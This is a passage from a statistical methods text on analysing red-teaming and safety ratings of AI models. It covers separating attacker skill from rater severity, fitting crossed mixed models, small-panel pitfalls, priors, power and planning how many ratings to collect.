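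NIST converted the answers to scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. For the three applications in its example, the scores were 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89 based on the successes red teamers reported, and 3.87, 5.40 and 4.24 based on annotators' judgments of whether the application broke its rules. Red teamers counted individual attacks, whereas annotators judged dialogues, so the gap does not show that red teamers were milder judges. If one of five attacks in a dialogue works, the red teamer reports a low success rate but the annotator records a violation. To compare how severely the two groups judge, both would have to answer the same question about the same output.

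Attacker skill still affects the results when separate people rate the attacks, however good the annotation is. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes a late 2024 exercise in which experts from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four AI models, and trained annotators followed a written guide in a separate annotation stage. Of the successful attempts, 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards in those languages, but acknowledges that the red teamers' language skills influenced the result.

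An automated judge is the cheapest independent rater, and it applies one standard to every attacker. But it may miss the kinds of harm that some attackers are best at eliciting. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 outputs that a person had labelled as successes, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. An attacker who specialized in misinformation would look unskilled in this classifier's ratings, even if people found the outputs harmful.

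### Attackers who rate one another

Attackers can also rate each other's outputs. Suppose attackers A and B both give their own outputs an average of 2.5, and then each rates the other's:

| | Outputs provoked by A | Outputs provoked by B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by A | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Ratings by B | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both people rate B's outputs one point higher than A's, so B is the more skilled attacker. A rates both sets of outputs one point higher than B does, so A is the harsher judge. In the self-ratings, these two differences cancelled out. If both self-ratings had been 3.0, the extra half point would be an authorship shift, provided it is the same for both people. With three or more attackers who all rate one another, an analyst can separate skill from severity without self-ratings. Adding self-ratings then gives each person's authorship shift.

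This remedy doesn't require more ratings. Suppose 50 attackers each make 100 attacks, and each output is rated once by another attacker chosen at random. If the variances are 0.5 for skill, 0.7 for severity, 0.8 for outputs and 1 for the residual, the averages alone would estimate each person's severity and skill with standard errors of about 0.15. If the attackers rated their own attacks instead, 5,000 ratings would not separate severity from skill.

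Choosing raters at random is essential because if attackers rated only the work of colleagues in their own speciality, a harsh group of raters would look like a skilled group of attackers. Letting raters decline outputs weakens the randomization. Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. This is a reasonable protection, but if the most sensitive reviewers skip the worst conversations, some of the highest ratings will be missing.

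The platform that hosted *Adversarial Nibbler* usually has participants check each other's submissions, but the organizers considered it unethical to require this for such disturbing material. The competition also had a leaderboard, which would have given participants a reason to mark down their rivals' submissions.

In Van Doren and Ford's first phase, raters could not score outputs to their own prompts. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used a similar rule on a larger scale. Its participants produced 8,360 dialogues with a Google model in January 2024. They could serve as attackers, annotators and arbitrators, but never saw the same dialogue twice. Of 313 participants, 286 attacked and 225 annotated at least once, so at least 198 did both. (Elsewhere the paper gives 227 attackers and 308 annotators and arbitrators, which would mean an overlap of at least 222.) With this much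 overlap, an analyst could estimate both skill as an attacker and severity as a rater for most participants.

Two annotators rated whether each dialogue broke a specified rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their reasoning. If their ratings differed by two or more steps, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. To estimate severity, an analyst should start with the first two, because the arbitrator has read the other annotators' explanations and sees only dialogues on which they strongly disagreed.

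Annotators were deliberately not assigned at random. Medical professionals judged dialogues about medical rules, fact-checkers judged those about public discourse, and attacks on a demographic group went mostly to annotators from that group. These in-group annotators found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech dialogues, and other annotators in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

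This matching makes it harder to compare the targeted groups. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the AI model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender than about others. But if Black women mostly judge attacks on Black women and Asian men mostly judge attacks on Asian men, differences in how harshly these annotators rate can produce the same pattern. A crossed model could partly adjust for these differences because 38% of the dialogues about demographic groups had annotators from outside the targeted group.

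Comparing in-group and out-group attackers is fairer, because both targeted the same groups. In-group attackers got the chatbot to break the targeted rule in 26% of attacks and out-group attackers in 29%, which is not a significant difference. It is unclear whose judgments these rates use. Attackers also labelled their own dialogues, and only they had to say whether the chatbot had broken any rule other than the assigned one. The paper also reports success rates for breaking any rule, so at least those rates may be based on self-ratings. If they are, a difference in how strictly in-group and out-group attackers rate could hide a difference in skill. Comparing the attackers' labels with the annotators' would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not do so.

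### When skill and severity are correlated

The usual crossed model assumes that attacker skill and rater severity are unrelated, but here both effects belong to the same person and could easily be correlated. People who notice subtle harm may be both better at provoking it and quicker to object to it. But experienced attackers may have seen so much bad material that they rate it less severely.

The correlation between skill and severity affects how misleading self-ratings are. If skill has a variance of 0.5 and severity 0.7, the variance of self-ratings between attackers is 1.2 when the two are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.8, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.6, which is less than the variance of severity alone.

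Allowing for a correlation doesn't help when the data contain only self-ratings, because it adds another unknown to a total that already couldn't be separated into its parts. When attackers rate one another, the data contain the information needed to separate them. A rating that person j gives to someone else's output and a rating that j's own output receives from a third person share only j, who is the rater in the first and the attacker in the second. Their covariance is therefore σ_ar, by the argument used earlier for shared raters and outputs.

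Many standard programs cannot estimate this covariance directly. In lme4, the package that both Ganguli and Judd used, an analyst normally enters attacker and rater as two separate groupings, and the software then assumes their effects are independent. If the data include self-ratings and the true correlation is positive, the extra variance between self-raters inflates the estimates for skill, severity or both. Leaving out self-ratings avoids most of this error. With 50 attackers who rate one another at random, only about 4% of pairs of ratings involve the same person in both roles.

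An analyst can estimate the correlation itself with Bayesian software that lets the skill and severity effects come from one joint distribution. Psychologists use this structure, which they call the *social relations model*, for groups whose members rate one another. But the precision of the estimate depends on the number of people, not the number of ratings. Even if an analyst knew the skill and severity of 50 attackers exactly, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14 when the true correlation is zero. With a team of that size, the analyst could detect a strong correlation but not rule out a moderate one.

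## Fitting the model and how estimates fail

Even a well-connected set of ratings can give misleading estimates. To fit a crossed GLMM, software looks for the intercept and variances that make the observed ratings most probable. This probability, the *likelihood*, has no exact formula, so programs either approximate it or draw random samples. Both methods can go wrong when there are few raters and few harmful outputs, as is usual in red-team data.

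### An integral that does not split

Nobody observes the severities or the output effects, so the likelihood has to average over every value they might take:

L(μ, σ_r, σ_o) = ∫ [product of P(rating | r_j, o_i) over all ratings] × [density of all r_j and o_i] dr do

If the model had random effects only for raters, each rater's ratings would be independent of everyone else's, and the integral would split into one small integral per rater. With five grid points per integral, the 252 raters in DICES would require 1,260 points.

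With crossed effects, the estimate of rater A's severity affects the estimate of output 1's harmfulness, which in turn affects the severity estimates for every other rater who judged that output. Jiang (2013), in *The subset argument and consistency of MLE in GLMM*, explains that the likelihood integral then has as many dimensions as there are raters and outputs combined and cannot be simplified further. For the DICES raters and 1,340 conversations together, a grid with five points per dimension would need more than 10^1,100 points. With a small panel, the outputs become independent once the raters' severities are fixed, but 12 raters still require a 12-dimensional grid of 244 million points.

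Statisticians met this problem in a data set on salamander mating, in which females and males were crossed. According to Jiang, they tested virtually every new numerical method for GLMMs on it.

### The Laplace approximation

The R package lme4 replaces the integral with an approximation. For yes/no labels and several AI models, the command is:

```
glmer(harmful ~ ai_model + (1 | rater) + (1 | output),
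      data = ratings, family = binomial)
```

Each term in brackets specifies a random effect. Every output needs a unique label, because if two AI models both have an "output 7", the software will treat them as one output. In *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, Ly, Christensen and colleagues recommend checking the number of groups in the printed summary, which would reveal this mistake.

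The program then works as follows:

1. It picks trial values for the fixed effects and the standard deviations.
2. It finds the most probable combination of severities and output effects given those values, by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems.
3. It measures how sharply the probability falls away from this peak and substitutes a normal curve with the same peak and curvature. The volume under a normal curve has a simple formula, which gives the approximate likelihood.
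4. It tries other values and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

Fitting the model gives one estimate for each fixed effect and each variance, standard errors for the fixed effects only, and a most probable value for each rater and output. Every trial requires solving equations with one unknown for each rater and output, but most of the coefficients are zero, so a laptop can handle a data set the size of DICES.

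The Laplace approximation is exact for normally distributed ratings but not for yes/no labels. Suppose the intercept is −3, output effects have a standard deviation of 2, and three equally severe raters judge each output. The exact probability that nobody flags an output is 73.7%, and the approximation gives 75.7%. The exact probability that all three flag it is 3.0%, and the approximation gives 2.9%. The approximate probabilities of zero, one, two and three flags add up to 101%.

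The errors shrink as each output gets more ratings. Ly and colleagues give an example where the errors are too large to ignore, a study of toenail infections with about 6.5 yes/no observations per patient. There the analyst needs *adaptive quadrature*, which evaluates the integral at several points around the peak instead of one. But lme4 offers quadrature only for models with a single random intercept, so it can't use quadrature for crossed raters and outputs.

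*Penalized quasi-likelihood*, an older method, is worse for this kind of data. Gao, Mo and Lyu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, note that it underestimates random-effect variances, particularly for yes/no responses in small groups. According to *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023), this bias can persist however much data the analyst collects. A rater variance estimated this way is therefore probably too small.

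Analysts can also refit the model with different optimizers, the routines that carry out step 4. In a study of cattle disease, Ly and colleagues tried seven, and all gave a between-herd standard deviation of 0.558. Such agreement shows that the optimizers found the peak of the approximate likelihood, but the exact likelihood may peak elsewhere.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids the integral by treating every severity and output effect as one more unknown. The R package brms uses almost the same formula:

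```
brm(harmful ~ ai_model + (1 | rater) + (1 | output),
    data = ratings, family = bernoulli(),
    prior = prior(normal(0, 1), class = "sd"))
```

For ordered ratings, the analyst replaces the family with `cumulative("probit")`, which lme4 lacks. The last line is a *prior*, a distribution that describes which standard deviations are plausible before anyone sees the ratings.

The program starts from arbitrary values for all the unknowns and moves repeatedly to new ones, spending more time where the likelihood multiplied by the prior is high. After a warm-up period, each set of values is a draw from the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values given the data and the prior. To get an interval for the rater variance, the analyst looks only at its values across the draws, which has the same effect as integrating over the other unknowns.

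Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 further draws. They check that the chains agree using R-hat, which should be close to 1. They also look for *divergences*, warnings that the sampler failed to follow the shape of the posterior. Divergences often occur when a variance may be close to zero, because the severities must then lie close together. Writing each severity as σ_r × z_j, where z_j has a standard normal distribution, usually helps, and brms does this automatically.

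The main drawback is slow fitting. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that brms took 157 seconds on a small data set and the fastest Laplace method took 0.1 seconds. On two data sets with crossed effects, brms did not finish within the time limit. These results are for quantile regression, which is a different kind of model.

Small panels can make some samplers much slower. The *Gibbs sampler* updates the intercept, then all the rater severities, then all the output effects, each time holding the rest fixed. In *Scalable inference for crossed random effects models*, Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Zanella (2018) derived how many steps it needs per roughly independent draw in a linear model with known variances. For a fully crossed design like Ford and colleagues' second phase, with 12 raters, 2,904 outputs, a rater variance of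 0.7 and a residual variance of 1, their formula gives about 2,034 steps. The sampler is slow because making all 12 raters slightly harsher and lowering the intercept to match barely changes the predictions, but it updates the severities and the intercept separately and can move each only in tiny steps.

Their *collapsed* sampler updates the intercept together with each set of effects, and in this design every step gives an independent draw. In a real data set of 73,421 lecture ratings, with effects for 2,972 students and 14 departments, the collapsed sampler needed about 5 steps per independent draw, compared with about 5,246 for the plain version. The collapsed sampler also slows down when two large groups of raters share no outputs, so poor mixing can be a sign that the design is disconnected.

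### Small panels and variances of zero

Suppose we estimate a rater variance of 0.7 from 12 raters whose severities are known almost exactly. The usual interval of two standard errors either side runs from 0.14 to 1.26, while the correct 95% interval, from the chi-squared distribution, runs from 0.35 to 2.02. The usual interval therefore excludes the possibility that the rater variance is far larger than the estimate. Ly and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such intervals often fail badly for variances, and in one of their examples the interval for a standard deviation included negative values.

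A *profile interval* is safer. For each candidate value of the rater standard deviation, the software fits the other parameters and keeps the value if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its overall maximum. A *parametric bootstrap*, which repeatedly simulates ratings from the fitted model and refits the model to them, is slower but more accurate. With MCMC, the posterior interval serves the same purpose.

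Maximum likelihood also underestimates the variance of rater severity when the panel is small, because it measures severities from the panel's own average. The estimate is about 8% too low with 12 raters and a third too low with three. For linear models, *restricted maximum likelihood* corrects this. Gao and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the correction also works for GLMMs fitted to independent groups of data, but their proof does not cover crossed raters and outputs.

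With so few raters, the estimated variance can also be exactly zero. Raters' averages differ somewhat by chance, and the estimate is zero when the observed difference is smaller than expected from chance alone. Suppose three raters judge the same 20 outputs, with a true severity variance of 0.1 and a residual variance of 1. In a linear model fitted by restricted maximum likelihood, the estimate is zero in 28% of such data sets. With five raters, it is zero in about 14%.

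Variance estimates can be fragile. In the cattle study, the estimated variance between the 15 herds fell to zero when Ly and colleagues added a random effect for each observation. In Judd and colleagues' models, the variance estimates came close to zero for the codes that nearly every reply received.

When the rater variance is estimated as zero, a profile interval will often show that substantial differences in severity between raters are still plausible, and the report should give the interval's upper end. Many analysts instead drop the random effect and report that the raters were equally severe.

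### Safety flags in a study of diabetes counselling

Rare harm was a problem in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered patients' questions about glucose readings, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Each of the 288 responses was then rated by three of the clinicians, who did not know who had written it and never rated their own. Guo and colleagues fitted linear mixed models to the quality scores, with random intercepts for case and rater. The chatbot scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians on a five-point scale.

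They did not model the safety flags, because so few responses were flagged:

| Safety flag | Clinicians' responses | Chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | 387 | 389 |
| Minor concern | 42 | 40 |
| Major concern | 3 | 3 |

Six major flags are too few for a crossed model. Even if all the ratings were independent, the data would be consistent with the chatbot's odds of a major flag being anywhere from about seven times lower to seven times higher. The published counts don't show who raised the flags, and one cautious clinician could have raised all six.

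Of the 864 ratings, 88 flagged a minor or major concern, which is enough to fit a yes/no model of any concern. With only six raters, though, the estimate of how much raters vary in severity would still be very imprecise. Treating the ratings as independent gives an odds ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.48. A crossed model would show how much that result depends on who rated. An ordered model would use both levels of concern, but its estimates would come almost entirely from the minor flags, so they would apply to major concerns only if the same differences held at both thresholds.

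Similar counts can also reflect different problems. Clinicians explained only 23 of their flags, and 20 of those comments were about the chatbot. Most were about whether a patient met the National Health Service's weight criteria for a type of diabetes drug.

### Coefficients that run to infinity

If someone repeated the diabetes study and both sources had the same true rate of major flags, one source would receive none about 10% of the time. The coefficient for the source would then have no finite estimate, a problem called *separation*. Separation is also why the Rasch analysis has no finite severity estimate for a rater who flags nothing.

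Suppose raters flag 12 of 500 outputs from AI model B and none of 500 from AI model A. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficient for A falls, so the optimizer stops at an arbitrary point. The software might report a coefficient of −18 with a standard error of 2,000 and a p-value of 0.99. If the outputs are independent, a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without the coefficient, gives a p-value below 0.0001. A reader who saw only the 0.99 would instead conclude that the models don't differ.

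A profile interval is correct in this case because it has an upper end but no lower one. For zero flags in 500 independent outputs, a simple calculation gives a similar upper bound of about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

A prior on the coefficient also produces a finite estimate but largely determines its size. If B's rate is known to be 2.4% and the prior for the difference in log-odds is normal with a mean of zero, the most probable rate for A is 0.38% if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 0.14% if it is 2, and 0.03% if it is 5. By default, brms puts a flat prior on such coefficients, which does not keep the estimate finite.

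### How much the prior decides

The prior for the rater standard deviation matters most in small panels. Suppose we know three raters' severities exactly, and these severities have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what the posterior implies about the population the raters came from. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Prior for the standard deviation | Posterior median | 95% interval |
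|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.1 | 0.6 to 45 |
| Half-normal with scale 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Half-normal with scale 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.48 |

The flat prior allows absurdly large values, and the narrowest one excludes the panel's true standard deviation. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal with scale 0.1 for differences between groups of benchmark tasks, and describe such priors as mildly informative. In their own example, an AI model answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds, which is much larger than one would expect under that prior. Thousands of questions kept the two success rates accurate despite the prior. The number of raters limits the evidence about how much they differ, so a panel rarely provides enough data to do the same. Even with 12 raters, the narrow prior would lower the most probable standard deviation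 from about 1 to 0.53.

Before fitting the model, an analyst can simulate ratings from the prior alone and check whether they look realistic. For example, if rater severity has a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds scale and the intercept is zero, about 65% of raters would flag an average output less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, which no safety team would expect. After fitting, the analyst should repeat the analysis with at least one wider and one narrower prior, and report the range of results if the rater share of the variance changes substantially.

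### Checks with simulated ratings

A *posterior predictive check* simulates new ratings from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. For harm ratings, the check should compare them separately for each rater, because the totals can match even when the model fits individual raters badly.

A rater's overall flagging rate is a weak test of the model, because the model has already adjusted that rater's severity to match it. A better test uses something the model does not fit directly, such as how often each rater flags plain refusals or requests about weapons. If a rater flagged 20 refusals and the simulations produce between 3 and 8, a single severity does not describe that rater. For ordered ratings, comparing the share of middle scores can similarly reveal centrality, the tendency to avoid extreme scores.

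Ly and colleagues caution that ordinary residual plots are less useful for yes/no data and point to the R package DHARMa, which computes residuals by simulation.

Simulation can also test the estimation method. The analyst keeps the actual list of who rated which output, chooses plausible variances, draws new severities and output effects, generates a rating for every pair on the list, and fits the model. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often the rater variance is estimated as zero, how often a coefficient runs to infinity, whether the Laplace estimates are too high or too low on average, and how many of the 95% intervals contain the true value. Using the actual list matters because the method could perform much better on a balanced design with the same number of ratings.

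### What theory guarantees

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the data grow. In 2013, Jiang gave the first proof that maximum likelihood is consistent for GLMMs with crossed effects. The question had been open for about 15 years, even for the simplest case, where both variances are known and only the intercept is unknown.

The proof starts with a small subset of the data that contains rater 1's rating of output 1, rater 2's rating of output 2, and so on. These ratings share no rater or output, so they are independent, and by standard theory they are enough to estimate the intercept consistently. Jiang then derived an inequality showing that if this subset makes a wrong value very unlikely, the likelihood from the full data will also rarely be higher at that value than at the true one.

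The argument extends to unknown variances by using two subsets of the ratings. In Jiang's example, some pairs of rater and output have two ratings, which identify the intercept and the sum of the rater and output variances. Ratings that share only a rater then separate the two variances. The theorem requires the numbers of raters and outputs both to grow, so it does not apply when a team keeps adding outputs for the same 12 raters.

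Justifying standard errors takes more than consistency. *Asymptotic Distribution of Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Jiang, 2025) proves that the estimates are also approximately normal in large samples with crossed effects. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Jiang, Wand and Ghosh, 2024) gives precise large-sample results for linear models, allowing unbalanced designs and random slopes. All these theorems concern the exact maximum of the likelihood, whereas lme4 maximizes an approximation. With three ratings per output, the resulting estimates can remain biased even with thousands of raters and outputs.

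### Very large data sets

Computing time becomes a problem for platforms with very many raters and outputs. Ghosh, Hastie and Owen (2020), in *Backfitting for large scale crossed random effects regressions*, compared lme4 with *backfitting*, which alternates between updating one set of effects and updating the other. In one simulation, doubling the data roughly doubled the time per step for backfitting but would more than quadruple it for lme4. Backfitting needed three to six steps to estimate the fixed effects, and this number did not grow with the data. Their method is for linear models. For yes/no data, *Scalable Krylov Subspace Methods for Generalized Mixed-Effects Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2025) speeds up the Laplace approximation, so it has that approximation's bias when each output has few ratings.

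Most red-teaming studies don't need these methods. With 12 raters, software can eliminate the output effects one at a time and solve the remaining 12 equations, so computation time grows only in proportion to the number of outputs.

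## Comparing models and deciding how many ratings to collect

Once a team has estimates of the variances, it can work out how much a published harm score might have differed with other raters and outputs, and plan how many of each to use next time. The examples below use variances of 0.7 for raters, 0.8 for outputs and 1 for the residual, which are close to the DICES estimates.

### The error of a mean harm score

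Suppose R raters each judge the same N outputs. The average of all their ratings is:

mean = μ + average of R severities + average of N output effects + average of RN residuals

The three averages are independent, so their variances add up. The variance of an average is the variance of one value divided by the number of values, which gives:

Var(mean) = σ_r²/R + σ_o²/N + σ_e²/(RN)

The first term does not depend on the number of outputs. With five raters, it is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 whether they judge a hundred outputs or a million.

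| Raters | Outputs | Ratings | Raters' part | Outputs' part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.26 |
| 20, of whom 5 judge each output | 100 | 500 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.21 |

Rating ten times as many outputs barely reduces the error in the first row, while spreading the original 500 ratings over 20 people nearly halves it. The last row is a partly crossed design with equal workloads, for which the residual variance is divided by the total number of ratings.

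Suppose, in a probit model, that raters in general would flag 10% of an AI model's outputs. A panel of five whose average severity is one standard deviation above the mean would flag about 14%, and a panel one standard deviation below the mean would flag about 6%. Yes/no labels carry less information than the perceived harm behind them, so their residual part is larger than in the table, but the raters' part is the same.

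A margin of error calculated as if the ratings were independent becomes more misleading as the data grow. In the first row of the table, a 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true mean only about 27% of the time. In the second row, that falls to 9%, because the interval is narrower but the estimate is no more accurate.

A small variance share therefore doesn't justify ignoring raters. In this example, rater severity accounts for 28% of the variance of a single rating but 93% of the error variance of the mean in the first row.

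### The difference between two AI models

When a team compares AI models, part of the error can cancel. For rater j, prompt k and AI model l, the rating is:

rating = μ + r_j + p_k + m_l + (rm)_jl + (pm)_kl + e_jkl

The new term, (rm)_jl, is the *rater-by-model interaction*. It measures how much harsher a rater is on one AI model than their general severity predicts. Someone who dislikes being lectured may rate a moralizing AI model more harshly, even without knowing which model wrote the output. When each AI model gives one response per prompt, the prompt-by-model term (pm)_kl also includes the chance variation between responses the same model could give to that prompt.

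Suppose the same R raters judge both models' responses to the same K prompts. Subtracting model B's average from model A's gives:

difference = m_A − m_B + average of [(rm)_jA − (rm)_jB] + average of [(pm)_kA − (pm)_kB] + average of [e_jkA − e_jkB]

The severities and the prompt effects have disappeared, because each occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So has any reaction a rater has to a prompt as such, for instance anger at every question about drugs. The error variance of the difference is:

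Var(difference) = 2 × [σ_rm²/R + σ_pm²/K + σ_e²/(RK)]

If each AI model has its own R raters, the raters' severities no longer cancel, and they add 2σ_r²/R to the variance of the estimated difference between two models. With a rater variance of 0.7 and five raters per model, the added variance is 0.28, which is a standard deviation of 0.53. Two equally harmful models would then appear to differ by more than half a point on the latent scale in about a third of studies, even with unlimited prompts.

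Giving each AI model its own prompts is much less of a problem than giving each its own raters, provided both sets of prompts are random draws from the same population. Separate prompts add 2σ_p²/K to the variance of the estimated difference between the models, where σ_p² is the prompt variance and K is the number of prompts per model. This term is usually small because there are usually many more prompts than raters. With a prompt variance of 0.4 and 200 prompts per model, it adds only 0.004.

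### One budget, three allocations

Suppose a team can afford ten raters who give 200 ratings each. Assume a prompt variance of 0.4, a prompt-by-model variance of 0.4 and a rater-by-model variance of 0.05. The table compares three ways to collect the 2,000 ratings of two AI models.

| Allocation | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of one model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: five raters judge A and five judge B, on the same 200 prompts | 0.55 | 0.39 |
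| Linked: all ten judge both models on 20 prompts, then five judge only A and five only B on another 160 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Shared: all ten judge both models on 100 prompts | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The linked allocation is nearly as good as the shared one, although each rater spends 90% of their time on one AI model. This suits a team whose raters need training for a particular product or language. But the gain depends on fitting a crossed model with a fixed effect for the AI model. A simple difference between the two averages would still have a standard error of about 0.45, because most of each average comes from one panel. These figures are based on known variances and numerical ratings, so a real study would be somewhat less precise.

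If the team only wants to compare the two AI models, giving each rater different prompts is more efficient than full crossing. If each of the ten raters judged both models on 100 prompts that no other rater saw, the team would cover 1,000 prompts and the standard error would fall to 0.11. But with only one rating per output, the team could not separate real differences between responses from noise in the judgments.

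In a fully crossed design with a fixed number of ratings, the error is smallest when raters and prompts contribute equally to it. For comparing models, the variances are 0.05 for raters and 0.4 for prompts, so the team would need one rater for every eight prompts, or about 11 raters and 91 prompts. For estimating a single AI model's score, the variances are 0.75 and 0.8, so the team would need almost as many raters as outputs. A team that wants to publish both a ranking and a harm rate should plan for the harm rate.

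The statistical model has to include the rater-by-model term. If the analyst leaves it out of the shared design, the standard error comes out at 0.10 instead of 0.14, and it seems to approach zero as prompts are added. In lme4, the random part of the formula would be:

```
(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:ai_model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | output)
```

Comparing the two models' separate intervals is also a mistake, because both scores contain the same raters' severities, which widen each interval but cancel in the difference. With the shared allocation, a difference of 0.28 is already significant, but the 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 1.1. Luettgau and colleagues, in their comparison of Bayesian models with t-tests, list non-overlapping intervals as grounds for inferring a difference. An analyst with MCMC draws can avoid this comparison by subtracting one model's value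 from the other's in every draw.

### Statistical power with human raters

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when there is a real one. For 80% power, the usual target, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or slightly more with so few raters. That is 1.55 for the separate allocation and 0.40 for the shared one. If raters flag 10% of one AI model's outputs, they would have to flag about 38% of a second model's outputs for the separate allocation to reliably detect the difference, compared with about 15% for the shared allocation.

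Low power also distorts significant results. If the true difference is 0.40, about 11% of studies using the separate design produce a significant result. An estimate must be larger than 1.08 in either direction to be significant, so every significant estimate is more than 2.7 times the size of the true difference, and some may have the wrong sign.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues showed how common this problem was in research on language models before red teaming became routine. They collected 117 comparisons in which people had rated generated text on a scale, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the number of raters for 28%.

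To estimate power, Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to several large sets of human ratings and simulated new experiments from the results. Each simulation used a baseline, an effect size and five variances: for workers, workers by model, items, items by model, and the residual. With the variances typical of most of their data, three workers and 100 items were too few to detect a difference of less than 0.2 between AI models on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item. These ratings concerned the quality of text, so the thresholds don't transfer directly to harm, but a red team can apply the same method to its own planned list of who will rate what.

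Such a simulation is only as accurate as the variances used in it. Suppose a pilot with five raters gives a severity variance of 0.7. Even if the pilot measured those five severities exactly, the 95% interval for the variance would run from 0.25 to 5.8. To reduce the raters' part of the standard error to 0.2, the team would need 18 raters if the variance were 0.7, but anywhere from 7 to 145 across the interval. Planning with a value from the upper half of the interval is safer, as is combining the pilot data with data from earlier studies that had more raters.

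### When the raters are fixed

If a team treats its raters as fixed, their severity and the rater-by-model interaction no longer count as error. For five raters and 100 outputs, the standard error of the mean falls from 0.39 to 0.10. The smaller figure applies only to how these five people would rate other outputs of the same kind.

That can be enough for a company with a permanent panel of policy reviewers. But if the company would still want to rely on the earlier result after someone equally qualified replaced a reviewer, it is treating its reviewers as a sample, and the error should include differences in their severity. NIST AI 800-3 makes the same distinction for questions when it separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

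If each AI model had its own panel of raters, treating raters as fixed would remove the 0.28 from the error variance, but the difference in severity between the panels would still bias the comparison.

### Total evaluation error in automated judging

The same arithmetic applies when language models do the rating. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, first released in April 2026, calls the result *total evaluation error* (TEE). Its formula has ten terms, covering items, wordings of the judge's instructions, judges, the interactions between them, the temperature setting and noise. Dividing each term by the planned number of items, wordings, judges or runs gives a study's expected error. The paper's main results all concern automated judges or answer keys, although one demonstration compares judges with human votes.

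In one simulation, wordings, judges and temperatures had equal variances. A naive 95% interval, based on one configuration and the spread between items, contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Accounting for wordings raised the coverage to about 52%, and adding judges raised it to about 84%. It reached 95% only when the analysis also included temperature. The variances were chosen to make the effect easy to see, so coverage may fall less far below 95% in real data.

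A second simulation resampled judgments of 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Three judges scored each pair under five wordings. The naive interval had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000, while the TEE interval stayed at 95% or above. But the target was the average of the same three judges and five wordings, so this result doesn't show that the interval would cover the verdict of new judges. It probably would not, because the framework multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and divides by three instead of two when calculating the judges' variance. If differences between judges were the only source of error, an interval built that way from three judges would contain the average of all comparable judges about 75% of the time.

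For safety ratings, the paper used 141 responses from four AI models to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Three judges classified them as safe or unsafe, and 94% were rated safe. The table shows how much each source contributed to the error variance of the overall safe rate.

| Source | Share of the error variance |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall severity | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
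| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Each other source | under 5% |

These are shares of the variance of a mean, whereas the DICES shares describe single ratings, so the two are not comparable. The paper's formula divides the item-by-judge variance by both the 141 items and the three judges, but divides the variance in judges' severity only by the three judges. In a single classification, the item-by-judge variance must therefore be about 50 times as large as the severity variance. The judges mostly disagreed about particular responses, but those disagreements averaged out over the 141 items, while the differences in severity did not.

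Whether judges count as fixed also affects whether to add judges or items next. With the shares in the table, going from three judges to six would cut the error variance by about 36%, and doubling the number of items would cut it by about 19%. The paper's supporting information, which also analyses 141 safety responses, uses a formula that leaves out the judges' overall severity. Under that formula, doubling the items cuts the variance by 38.7%, and adding items is the best option.

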